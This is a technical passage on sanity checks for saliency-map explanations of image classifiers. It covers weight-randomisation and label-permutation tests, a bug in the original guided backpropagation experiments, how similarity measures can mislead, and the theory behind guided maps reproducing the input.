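The mixed verdict comes from this multiplication by the input. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation of the magnitudes also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. If $u$ and $v$ are two unrelated gradients, the products $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$ share the factor $x_i$, so both tend to be large where the input is large, but their signs agree only by chance. The effect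 is strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, so every such map is zero there too. RectGrad also multiplies by the input, so some of the similarity between its maps before and after randomisation may come from the input rather than from its backward filter.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had similar SSIM values, the highest of the methods tested, so all three would have failed if SSIM had been the only measure.

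Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. They also computed maps of a child's skeletal X-ray using two versions of Inception v4, one trained to estimate bone age and one with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using training data or the classifier. On three ImageNet photographs, its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, and guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM. People also expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges, so they could easily mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

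They then multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which blanked out everything except the edges, and computed the maps again. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full photograph. This shows that the guided maps consist mostly of edges, but a faithful map would too if the network relied on edges. The resemblance is evidence against guided backpropagation only in combination with the cascade, which tests whether the edges in the map depend on what the network learned.

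Even the plain gradient can draw edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one $3 \times 3$ filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine neighbouring units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, and the gradient changes. A random filter does this as well as a learned one. Maps from a trained and a random convolutional network may therefore share some structure even if the method is faithful, which is another reason to run the cascade on a reference method as well.

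### Retraining on permuted labels

The companion test changes the training data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Such a network has to memorise its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

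They explain the test's purpose with a medical example. If doctors' diagnoses were randomly reassigned among CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, they could not have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The results for guided backpropagation are less clear-cut here than in the cascade. Its maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have accepted them as an explanation. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially.

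This test takes more compute than the cascade because it requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the digit and clothing datasets. It also needs a control, because two networks trained on the same correct labels from different starting weights will also have different maps. Only a change larger than the difference between two such networks can be attributed to the labels.

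### The bug

The last step of guided backpropagation multiplies the signal by the first layer's weights, so the map is a weighted sum of copies of that layer's filters. Replacing the learned filters with random ones therefore has to change at least the map's fine detail. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that guided maps do not change at all, even in a completely random network.

Sixt and colleagues reran the cascade in 2020 and got different guided maps from those in the 2018 paper. In a footnote, they report confirming a bug in the original implementation that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The 2018 result for those layers is therefore an artefact of the code.

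They used the same networks, sample size and measure as in their random-logit test, with 99% bootstrap intervals. Guided backpropagation maps stayed identical when they randomised only VGG-16's last layer. When they randomised further down, the methods split into the same two groups as before. One group kept SSIM values close to 1 even when convolutional layers were random, and the other was sensitive to the randomisation. The same two groups appeared on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer.

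Sixt and colleagues also found this failure in methods that the 2018 paper had not tested, including DeconvNet, RectGrad, Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. Khakzar and colleagues likewise report in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* that rules that pass back only positive information fail the test.

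### Partly trained networks

Nie and colleagues had already published results in 2018 that did not fit the claim of complete insensitivity. They computed guided maps of a photograph of a tabby cat on partly trained versions of VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. In their first series, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random, which produces the same kind of network as a cascade stopped partway.

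The guided map was almost the same as in the fully trained network when the convolutional layers were trained only up to the start of the fifth and last group and all the dense layers were random. With fewer trained convolutional layers, more of the background appeared in the map. In a completely random VGG-16, the map showed every fine detail of the photograph, whereas the trained network's map kept only some patches of it.

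In the second series, they loaded the trained weights for every layer except one, leaving that layer random. A random first convolutional layer made the guided map blurry. A random layer at the start of the third group left the map sharp but with much of the background visible, and one at the start of the fifth group left it sharp and free of background. Early convolutional layers therefore affect the guided map more than late ones. In the 2018 single-layer experiments, by contrast, Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change whichever layer they randomised. The bug may well explain the disagreement, since it concerned the early layers specifically, but the two groups also used different networks.

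Nie and colleagues judged these maps by eye on a few images, while Sixt and colleagues used a numerical measure on 200 images. Their results agree about the dense layers. On the convolutional layers, Nie and colleagues describe visible changes, but Sixt and colleagues report high similarity for the group as a whole. These findings can both be true because a map can gain some background and still have a high SSIM if its strongest edges stay where they were.

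The 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation therefore holds in a narrower form. On VGG-16, the maps hardly depend on the dense layers but do depend on the convolutional ones, especially the earliest. This is still a serious failure for a method that is supposed to explain class decisions, because the last layers turn image features into class scores. If randomizing those layers hardly changes the map, the map cannot show why the network chose one class over another. It may still contain information about the early filters. Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to examine the first layers of an ImageNet network and found aliasing there.

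Later accounts often repeat the original conclusion without the correction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that guided maps remain similar throughout the cascade, even after the whole model has changed. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as independent of the model's parameters and training data.

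### Running the cascade

A tester can run the cascade on any trained network without training anything:

1. For each image, record the class that the trained network ranks first, and compute and store the map for that class.
2. Replace the parameters of the last layer.
3. Run the images through the network again and check that the logits have changed.
4. Compute the map for the recorded class, scale it, and compare it with the stored map.
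5. Replace the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the whole network is random.
6. Repeat the cascade with other random seeds, and do the same for a reference method such as the plain gradient.

The recorded class matters because a damaged network usually ranks a different class first. If the software explains the new top class at every step, the tester cannot tell whether the change in class or the change in weights altered the map.

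Randomising layers from the top down is a stricter test of guided backpropagation than randomising them from the bottom up. A bottom-up cascade starts by replacing the first layer's filters, which changes the guided map directly and also changes every activation above. The map could therefore change clearly at this first step even if guided backpropagation ignored the dense layers completely. Randomising each layer on its own avoids this problem and shows which layers the map depends on, but it requires a separate set of maps for each layer, and the rest of the network may partly compensate for the random layer.

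Adebayo and colleagues drew new weights from a truncated normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for their small convolutional network, and found the same results with a uniform distribution. Nie and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1. This difference can greatly change the scale of the activations. In a layer of $3 \times 3$ filters over 512 channels, each unit adds up $9 \times 512 = 4608$ products, so random weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no bias multiply the root-mean-square activation by about $\sigma\sqrt{4608/2} = 48\sigma$. This factor is roughly 0.5 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 5 for $\sigma = 0.1$. After a dozen such layers, the activations nearly vanish at $\sigma = 0.01$ and grow enormously at $\sigma = 0.1$.

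In a network without biases, the scale of the random weights cancels out once the tester normalises the maps. If some layers keep their trained biases, those biases determine which units are active when the random weights are tiny. It is safer to replace the biases too and to match the spread of the weights to the size of each layer, as standard initialisation schemes do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists another option, which is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer instead of drawing new ones. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights and keeps their distribution, including the share that is positive.

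Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a stored mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. Adebayo and colleagues reset these variables together with the filters in each block of Inception v3. If the tester resets only the filters, a layer meant to be random keeps its learned scale and shift, and the stored mean and variance no longer match its activations. Resetting the variables too removes the learned values, but it sets the stored mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so the layer no longer normalises its activations. The tester can restore normalisation by running a batch of images through the random layer and recomputing the mean and variance.

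Sixt and colleagues' 200 images were enough to distinguish narrow groups with a clear gap between them. Their intervals describe variation across images, not across random draws of the weights. In the three-unit network above, the guided map for class B was $(1,0)$ after scaling. Suppose the tester randomises the output weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The new map is $(1,0)$ in a quarter of draws, $(0,1)$ in a quarter, a mixture in a quarter, and empty in the remaining quarter because both active units have negative weights. One draw could therefore make the method look completely insensitive or completely sensitive. Larger networks average over many units, so a single draw should matter less, but running a few seeds takes little compute.

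The third step, checking the logits, guards against software that computes maps from an old copy of the network. The tester should compare the ranking of the classes before and after randomisation, because a change in scale alone would alter the logits but not the decision. Classification accuracy should also fall to about chance once the last layer is random. Even if the logits change, the backward pass may still use the old weights, so the tester can also check whether the gradient map has changed and whether any two maps are identical to the last digit. In guided backpropagation, an exact match after the first layer's filters have changed would almost certainly indicate a bug like the one in the 2018 code.

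Methods that start from the logit's value also need a check for sign flips, because randomising the last layer can make the recorded class's logit negative. In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, this sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map for deep Taylor decomposition and the z-plus rule, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher SSIM. Without this correction, a change of sign alone would have looked like sensitivity to the weights.

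### Recent uses

The cascade is now a routine check for new attribution methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies it to WAM, a wavelet-based method, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The rank correlation with the original map drops significantly as the test resets layers to random initial values from top to bottom. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both the weight test and the label test to networks that locate and name objects. The outcome can also depend on the images and the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passes a version of the test that uses specially constructed tasks.

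Software packages such as Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, have made the test easier to run. Quantus offers top-down, bottom-up and independent randomisation. Meijer and Bos (2025) used it in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* to test their method for explaining why a network places two items close together or far apart. The method hides random parts of one image, measures how far the network's output then lies from its output for the other item, and builds a map from the parts that made the largest difference. Meijer and Bos tested the method on a picture of a bee, with a picture of a fly as the reference, using VGG16 and shuffling the weights within layers.

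| Mode | Range of Spearman correlations over 16 layers |
|---|---|
| Top-down | $-0.27$ to $0.28$ |
| Bottom-up | $-0.18$ to $0.30$ |
| Independent | $0.10$ to $0.92$ |

In both cascades, the map lost its structure as soon as one layer was random, and Meijer and Bos conclude that the map depends strongly on the model. Correlations of 0.3 or $-0.27$ are unsurprising for unrelated maps here, because the method's default masks divide the image into an $8 \times 8$ grid. A map therefore has only about 64 independent values, and chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{63} \approx 0.13$.

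The results are less uniform in the independent mode, where twelve of the sixteen correlations are above 0.3 and one is 0.92. For guided backpropagation, such a high value would suggest that the backward rule does not depend on that layer's weights. Distance Explainer has no backward rule, and the weights can affect its map only through the network's outputs. Shuffling that layer must therefore have left the outputs for the masked images in much the same order of distance from the reference. A high correlation can thus mean that the network's behaviour changed little rather than that the method is insensitive to the change. Meijer and Bos could distinguish these two explanations by reporting, for each shuffled layer, how well the order of the 1,000 masked images by distance matches the original order.

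## Measuring how similar two maps are

Both sensitivity tests compute a similarity score for a pair of maps. The score depends on the similarity measure and on how the tester preprocesses the maps. With integrated gradients, the same pair can score almost 1 or almost 0, depending on whether the tester keeps the signs of the map values.

### What each measure ignores

SSIM slides a small window over both maps and computes a value at every position. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean scores of maps $A$ and $B$ inside the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ their covariance. The value is

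$$L\cdot P,\quad\text{where}\quad L=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}\quad\text{and}\quad P=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2},$$

and the SSIM of the two maps is its average over all positions. The first factor compares the average level of the scores and the second compares their pattern. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. They depend on the range of possible scores, and common choices for maps scaled to run from 0 to 1 are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

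The constants largely determine the score wherever both maps are nearly blank. If all scores in both windows are zero, both factors equal 1. Two maps that are blank in the same 85% of positions therefore have an SSIM of about 0.85, even if the rest of their content is unrelated. Sixt and colleagues ran RectGrad at the 98th percentile, so part of its SSIM near 1 may come from shared empty areas. Their separate measurement of how parallel the backward signals become also counts against RectGrad.

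Spearman's rank correlation, with $R$ for a pixel's rank within its own map, is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R(A),R(B))}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}.$$

Besides the size of the scores, it ignores where the pixels lie, so shuffling both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged.

The third measure compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The gradients here are changes in the map's values from one pixel to the next, not gradients of the network. The method divides a map into cells, records how strong the edges are in each direction within each cell, and lists the results. Adebayo and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the two maps' lists. HOG does not record where an edge lies within its cell. The usual version also treats opposite directions as the same, so it does not distinguish scores that rise across an edge from scores that fall.

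The next table shows the values of the three measures after one of two identical maps is changed. Before the change, all three equal 1. The SSIM values assume that the variances are well above $C_2$.

| Change to one map | SSIM | Spearman | HOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores doubled | 0.64 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| A constant added to all scores | Falls | 1 | 1 |
| All signs reversed | Anywhere from $-1$ to 1 | $-1$ | 1 |
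| Thin lines shifted by one pixel | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | Hardly changes |

SSIM can score a map and its negative as nearly identical, because reversing the signs can make both of its factors negative. In a window whose mean score is far from zero, both factors are close to $-1$, so their product is close to 1. In a window whose mean is zero, only the second factor changes sign, and SSIM is close to $-1$.

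The measures also disagreed in practice. In the Inception v3 cascade, the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell sharply while HOG similarity and SSIM stayed high, even though Adebayo and colleagues computed both without taking absolute values. The disagreement is unsurprising for HOG, at least, because the bird's outline remained and HOG is insensitive to a change of sign across it.

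### Signs, zeros and scale

Adebayo, Gilmer and Goodfellow (2018) used an early form of the weight test in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped devise integrated gradients, replied in *A Note About* that the method appeared insensitive because of how the workshop paper processed the maps. They repeated the cascade on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, using 50 images and a black baseline, and computed the rank correlation in three ways.

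| Scores compared | Rank correlation as the cascade proceeds |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Stays close to 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black in the image | Falls sharply after the output layer, then stays near 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0 |

The method therefore fails on absolute values and passes when the tester keeps the signs.

The correlation near 1 comes mostly from black pixels. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a pixel that has the same value in the image and in the baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Both rankings then put the same pixels at the bottom. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, these tied pixels get their average rank, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then about

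$$\frac{3p}{1+p+p^2},$$

which gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation with random vectors, where the correlation exceeded 0.8 once half the entries were zero in both. Signed maps avoid the problem if they have about as many positive as negative scores, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking and add nothing to the covariance.

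Both maps include the input as a factor, which keeps their correlation from falling much below 0.4, so the plateau there is not evidence of partial insensitivity. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 in the same kind of comparison. The maps from the trained and randomised networks were therefore no more similar than the shared input alone would make them. A tester can compute this baseline for any method that multiplies by the input, including RectGrad, and should compare the result with it instead of with zero.

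Whether to keep the signs depends on what they mean and on what the reader will see. In integrated gradients, a negative score means that a pixel lowered the output relative to the baseline, so removing the sign removes part of the explanation. Sundararajan and Taly show strokes of a handwritten 8 switching from positive to negative as the cascade proceeds. A heat map of absolute values hides this switch, so the map changes little for a reader who sees only that version. It makes sense to test a map in the form people will use, and to report the signed result as well when the method gives the signs a meaning.

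When randomisation turned an entire z-plus map negative, Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher SSIM. This is much stricter than taking absolute values, which ignores sign changes at individual pixels. For example, suppose randomisation changes a four-pixel map from $(4,-3,2,-1)$ to $(4,3,-2,-1)$. The rank correlation is 1 on absolute values, 0.2 on signed values, and $-0.2$ with the inverted map, so the higher of the last two is 0.2. If every sign had changed, the correlation with the inverted map would be 1.

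Keeping the higher of two values slightly raises the score of unrelated maps. If their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, as it would for a map with about 64 independent values, the higher value averages about 0.10. The effect is much smaller for detailed maps.

Scaling can also change the result. Dividing a map by its largest score makes every other value depend on a single pixel. If two maps are identical except for one extreme pixel that doubles the maximum of one map, scaling halves that map's other scores relative to the other map's, and by the table above the SSIM falls to between 0.64 and 0.8. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, point out that the maximum is also statistically unstable. For draws from a normal distribution, it keeps growing with the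 number of draws instead of settling at a fixed value.

They recommend dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score, so that the average squared distance from zero is 1. They prefer this to dividing by the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because in these methods a score of zero means "no contribution" and the mean score has no particular meaning. The scaled scores have no fixed range, so this method is better for comparing maps than for displaying them.

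Scaling integrated gradients maps also hides the sum of the raw scores, which equals the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline. In Sundararajan and Taly's experiment, this sum approached zero as more layers became random, but the pictures did not show this because each had its own colour scale.

### Why noise gets the best score

A tester who wants a map to change under randomisation looks for a low similarity score. Binder and colleagues prove that noise achieves this more easily than any informative map. Their Theorem 1 considers one patch of two maps, $A$ from the trained network and $B$ from the randomised one. It holds the expected means fixed and assumes that the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero or positive. Under these conditions, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute value of SSIM, and this minimum is at most

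$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

With the variances fixed, the second factor of SSIM increases with $\sigma_{AB}$, so over non-negative covariances it is smallest at $\sigma_{AB}=0$, where it equals the bound. The absolute value of the first factor is at most 1 because $2|\mu_A\mu_B| \le \mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. The product therefore cannot exceed the bound.

For maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, take $C_2 = 0.0009$ and a variance of 0.04 in each patch, which means a standard deviation of 0.2. The bound is

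$$\frac{0.0009}{0.04+0.04+0.0009} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0809} \approx 0.011.$$

If the patches instead had a correlation of 0.5 and equal means, their SSIM would be about 0.51. A random number generator that used neither the image nor the network would produce uncorrelated maps, and its score of near 0.011 would look like an excellent result.

The assumption about the covariance matters little. A negative covariance can lower the absolute value further, but only from 0.011 to 0. In a real patch of independent noise, the measured covariance will differ from zero by chance. With 49 pixels, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.14, but these deviations largely cancel when SSIM averages over the whole map.

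The bound also shows why SSIM treats faint maps differently from strong ones. If both variances are 0.0001, the bound rises to $0.0009/0.0011 \approx 0.82$. Two unrelated patches with equal means reach this value, so SSIM would rate them as very similar just because both are nearly flat.

Other measures do not solve the problem. Binder and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rank correlation, which is zero when the ranks are uncorrelated. They also consider the mean squared difference between maps scaled to have a mean squared score of 1. This difference equals 2 minus twice the average product of the scaled scores, so it is 2 for uncorrelated maps with zero mean. It can exceed 2 only if the maps have a negative covariance or means of opposite sign. In their experiments with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

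Gradient maps benefit because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so much between nearby inputs that they statistically resemble noise. Binder and colleagues write that this carries over to the gradient multiplied by the input and, to a lesser degree, to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. A simple model shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose a map consists of a pattern with variance $s^2$, which stays exactly the same when the weights change, and noise with variance $n^2$, which is unrelated between the two networks. The correlation between the maps is

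$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}.$$

Without noise, the similarity between the two maps is 1 and the method fails the sensitivity test. When the noise variance is nine times the pattern variance, the similarity is 0.1 and the method seems to pass, although changing the weights has not changed the pattern.

Unlike the noise in this model, the gradient's speckles are determined by the network's weights, so a change in them is a real response. The plain gradient still passes the test. But if one method ends the cascade with an SSIM of 0.1 and another with 0.3, the difference may come from how noisy their maps are, and it gives no reason to prefer the first. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

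The theorem explains low similarity scores, so it does little to defend guided backpropagation, whose maps stay almost identical when VGG-16's last layer is randomised. But it implies that the gap between the scores of guided backpropagation and the gradient in such an experiment overstates how much more the gradient's useful content depends on the weights. Binder and colleagues raise separate objections about what randomisation does to the network itself.

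### Averaging the noise away

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. They call the weight test the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) and the first repair smooth MPRT. The tester makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes a map for every copy on both the original and the randomised network. The score compares the two averages:

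$$\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x+\eta_i,\theta,c),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x+\eta_i,\theta',c)\right).$$

In the model above, averaging 50 copies with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fiftieth and raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85, making the unresponsive pattern visible.

Hedström and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet images, SSIM, and the scaling that Binder and colleagues recommend. The scores changed sharply up to 50 copies and little after that. As expected, averaging worsened the scores of the gradient-based methods most, clearly raising their SSIM values, and hardly changed the scores of guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule.

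Overall, however, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the kind of noise that averaging removes had caused most of this difference, averaging should have reduced the difference by much more than a tenth. The remaining difference could reflect a real difference in sensitivity, or noise that nearby copies of an image share.

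These experiments also randomised the network from the input upwards. In a separate comparison of the two orders, Hedström and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, changed more when randomisation ran from the bottom up. The new first-layer filters alone could account for the change in guided backpropagation.

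A more basic problem with Smooth MPRT is that applying it to the gradient really tests SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues concede that it blurs the distinction between such methods, and that noise is arguably a property of the method that its users will encounter. The procedure also needs at least 50 times as many maps and a suitable noise level, which they say may be hard to choose for climate data.

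### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

The second repair, efficient MPRT, avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. The tester sorts each map's scores into $B$ bins, computes the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and takes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and highest when the scores are spread evenly over all bins. If $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat e$ the map from a completely random one, the result is

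$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A positive value means the map became more complex. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network gives less certain predictions, so a faithful explanation of it should contain less information and look more random.

The histograms had 100 bins. Suppose 90% of a map's pixels fall into one bin and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99. Its entropy is 0.78, using natural logarithms. If randomisation leaves only half of the pixels in that bin and spreads the others evenly, the entropy rises to 2.99, a relative increase of about 2.8. The tester needs only two maps per image and doesn't have to scale them separately, because the bins adapt to each map's range.

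This fix stops the test from rewarding pure noise. A method that returns random numbers has the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0, which is neutral, whereas SSIM would give it a nearly perfect result. Hedström and colleagues compared random maps, as a control, with ten attribution methods. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet on two small image datasets. The control consistently ranked lower under efficient MPRT than under the original test, but in some settings it still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP-ε, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps negative contributions.

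No method was best on all the networks and datasets, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 order. Two features of efficient MPRT limit what this reversal can show:

- It compares the trained network only with a completely random one, so a guided map can score well here even if it ignores the dense layers.
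- A rise in entropy can have an unwelcome cause. The extra detail that Nie and colleagues saw in guided maps from a random VGG-16 probably widens the spread of scores and so raises the entropy, yet that detail comes from the image.

Entropy also ignores position. If the highlighted area moved from a dog to a cat but the distribution of scores stayed the same, efficient MPRT would give 0. A faithful map also need not become more complex when the network becomes random. For a linear function, the gradient map is the list of weights. If the trained weights are spread evenly over their range and the random ones follow a bell curve, the entropy falls and efficient MPRT gives a negative result, although the gradient describes both functions perfectly. The result also depends on the number of bins. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 by trial after standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results,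 and they warn that the size of the object in the image may also affect the outcome.

To compare the three versions of the test, they measured how reliably each behaved under small and large disturbances of the images and the weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a small disturbance, and react to a large one. They averaged these measurements into a value between 0 and 1 for each of sixteen combinations of network, dataset and group of attribution methods. Efficient MPRT had the highest average in nine and smooth MPRT in seven, but in eight the original test beat one of the two. Many differences were tiny. For one group of methods on VGG-16, the three values were 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. The highest value overall was 0.740. These values measure only how consistently a test behaves, not whether it evaluates attribution methods correctly.

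## Why guided backpropagation and DeconvNet largely reproduce the input image

In a VGG-16 with completely random weights, the guided backpropagation map shows every fine detail of the photograph. The network has learned nothing, so the detail must come from the image and from the way the backward pass treats it. In the theory Nie and colleagues published in 2018, averaging over many filters turns the guided signal back into the input.

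### A random network with one hidden layer

The theory starts with an image $x$, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a dense layer that computes the logits. The convolutional layer applies $N$ filters $w_1,\dots,w_N$, each with $p$ weights, to $J$ small patches of the image. Patch $j$ is $y_j = D_j x$, where the matrix $D_j$ cuts the patch out of the image. Its transpose $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place and fills the rest of the image with zeros. The logit for class $c$ is

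$$S_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{ij}^{c}\,\max(0,\,w_i^T y_j),$$

where the top weight $v_{ij}^{c}$ connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class. Nie and colleagues draw all filter weights and top weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet then all give a map of the form

$$\phi_c(x)=\frac{1}{Z_c}\sum_{j=1}^{J} D_j^T\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_{ij}^{c})\,\tilde w_{ij},$$

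where $Z_c$ only scales the result. The methods differ in $h$ and $\tilde w_{ij}$.

| Method | $h(v)$ | $\tilde w_{ij}$ | Mean of one term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $v$ | $w_i$ if the filter is active at patch $j$, otherwise 0 | 0, because the top weights average to 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $\max(0,v)$ | $w_i$ if the filter is active at patch $j$, otherwise 0 | A positive multiple of the patch |
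| DeconvNet | $\max(0,v)$ | $w_i$ for every filter | 0, because the filters average to 0 |

In guided backpropagation, the inner sum for each patch adds $N$ random vectors. When $N$ is large, this sum is close to $N$ times the mean of one term. The top weights are independent of the filters, so that mean is the product of the mean rectified top weight and the mean of $\tilde w_{ij}$.

The backward ReLU makes the mean top weight positive by setting to zero the negative values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The mean becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.40\,\sigma$.

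To find the mean of $\tilde w_{ij}$, split each filter into a component along the patch and components at right angles to it. Whether the filter is active depends only on the component along the patch, because $w_i^T y_j$ is that component times the patch's length. Among active filters, the components at right angles are therefore positive as often as negative, and they average to zero. The component along the patch is positive for every active filter. Counting inactive filters as zero, its mean is again $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so

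$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_{ij}^{c})\,\tilde w_{ij}\;\approx\;\frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the class. Putting all the patches back in their places gives the input image, up to scale, if every pixel lies in the same number of patches and all patches have the same length $\lVert y_j\rVert$. In photographs, patches differ in length, and dividing by $\lVert y_j\rVert$ makes a patch of faint texture count as much as one with strong contrast. The map is therefore a version of the photograph with its local contrast evened out, which a viewer would still recognise.

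The gradient keeps the signs of the top weights, so its terms have mean zero. Random fluctuations make their sum grow only like $\sqrt N$, while the guided sum grows like $N$. Nie and colleagues prove that for large $N$ the gradient map is approximately normal noise, and they conclude that it conveys little about the image or the logits. This conclusion is too strong for the logits, because the gradient is still the exact derivative of the logit. It looks like noise because this network's weights are random.

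### Eight filters

A two-pixel patch illustrates the averaging. Suppose it has eight filters of length 1, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and an input of length 1 along the filter at 0°. The filters at 0°, 45° and 315° are active. Those at 90° and 270° have a pre-activation of zero, and the other three have negative pre-activations.

Suppose the active filters have top weights of $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, in that order. The gradient is

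$$(1,0)-(0.71,0.71)+(0.71,-0.71)=(1,-1.41),$$

and its cosine with the input is 0.58. Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the weight $-1$, which leaves

$$(1,0)+(0.71,-0.71)=(1.71,-0.71),$$

with a cosine of 0.92.

A different class has different top weights. If each weight is $+1$ or $-1$, the three active filters allow eight combinations. The gradient's cosine with the input is positive in four and negative in four, and the average is 0. The guided signal is zero when all three weights are negative. In the other seven combinations, its cosine with the input is between 0.71 and 1.

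Two classes can still have very different guided signals here. If one class has its only positive weight at 45° and the other at 315°, their signals are at right angles. The theory needs many filters to make such extremes unlikely.

### Why small filters matter

Nie and colleagues estimate that about $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters are enough for the mean of the $\tilde w_{ij}$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value with high probability, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A $3\times3$ filter over three colour channels has $p=27$ inputs, so keeping the error within 0.1 takes on the order of 1,000 filters. With $\sigma=1$, that error is a quarter of the expected value's length, which is 0.40.

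A variance calculation that includes the random top weights gives an approximate cosine between the guided signal and a single patch:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi^2 p/N}}.$$

For 27 inputs and 1,000 filters, this is 0.89. The gradient's cosine with the patch has a random sign and a typical size of $1/\sqrt p$, or 0.19. Adding filters does not increase this size.

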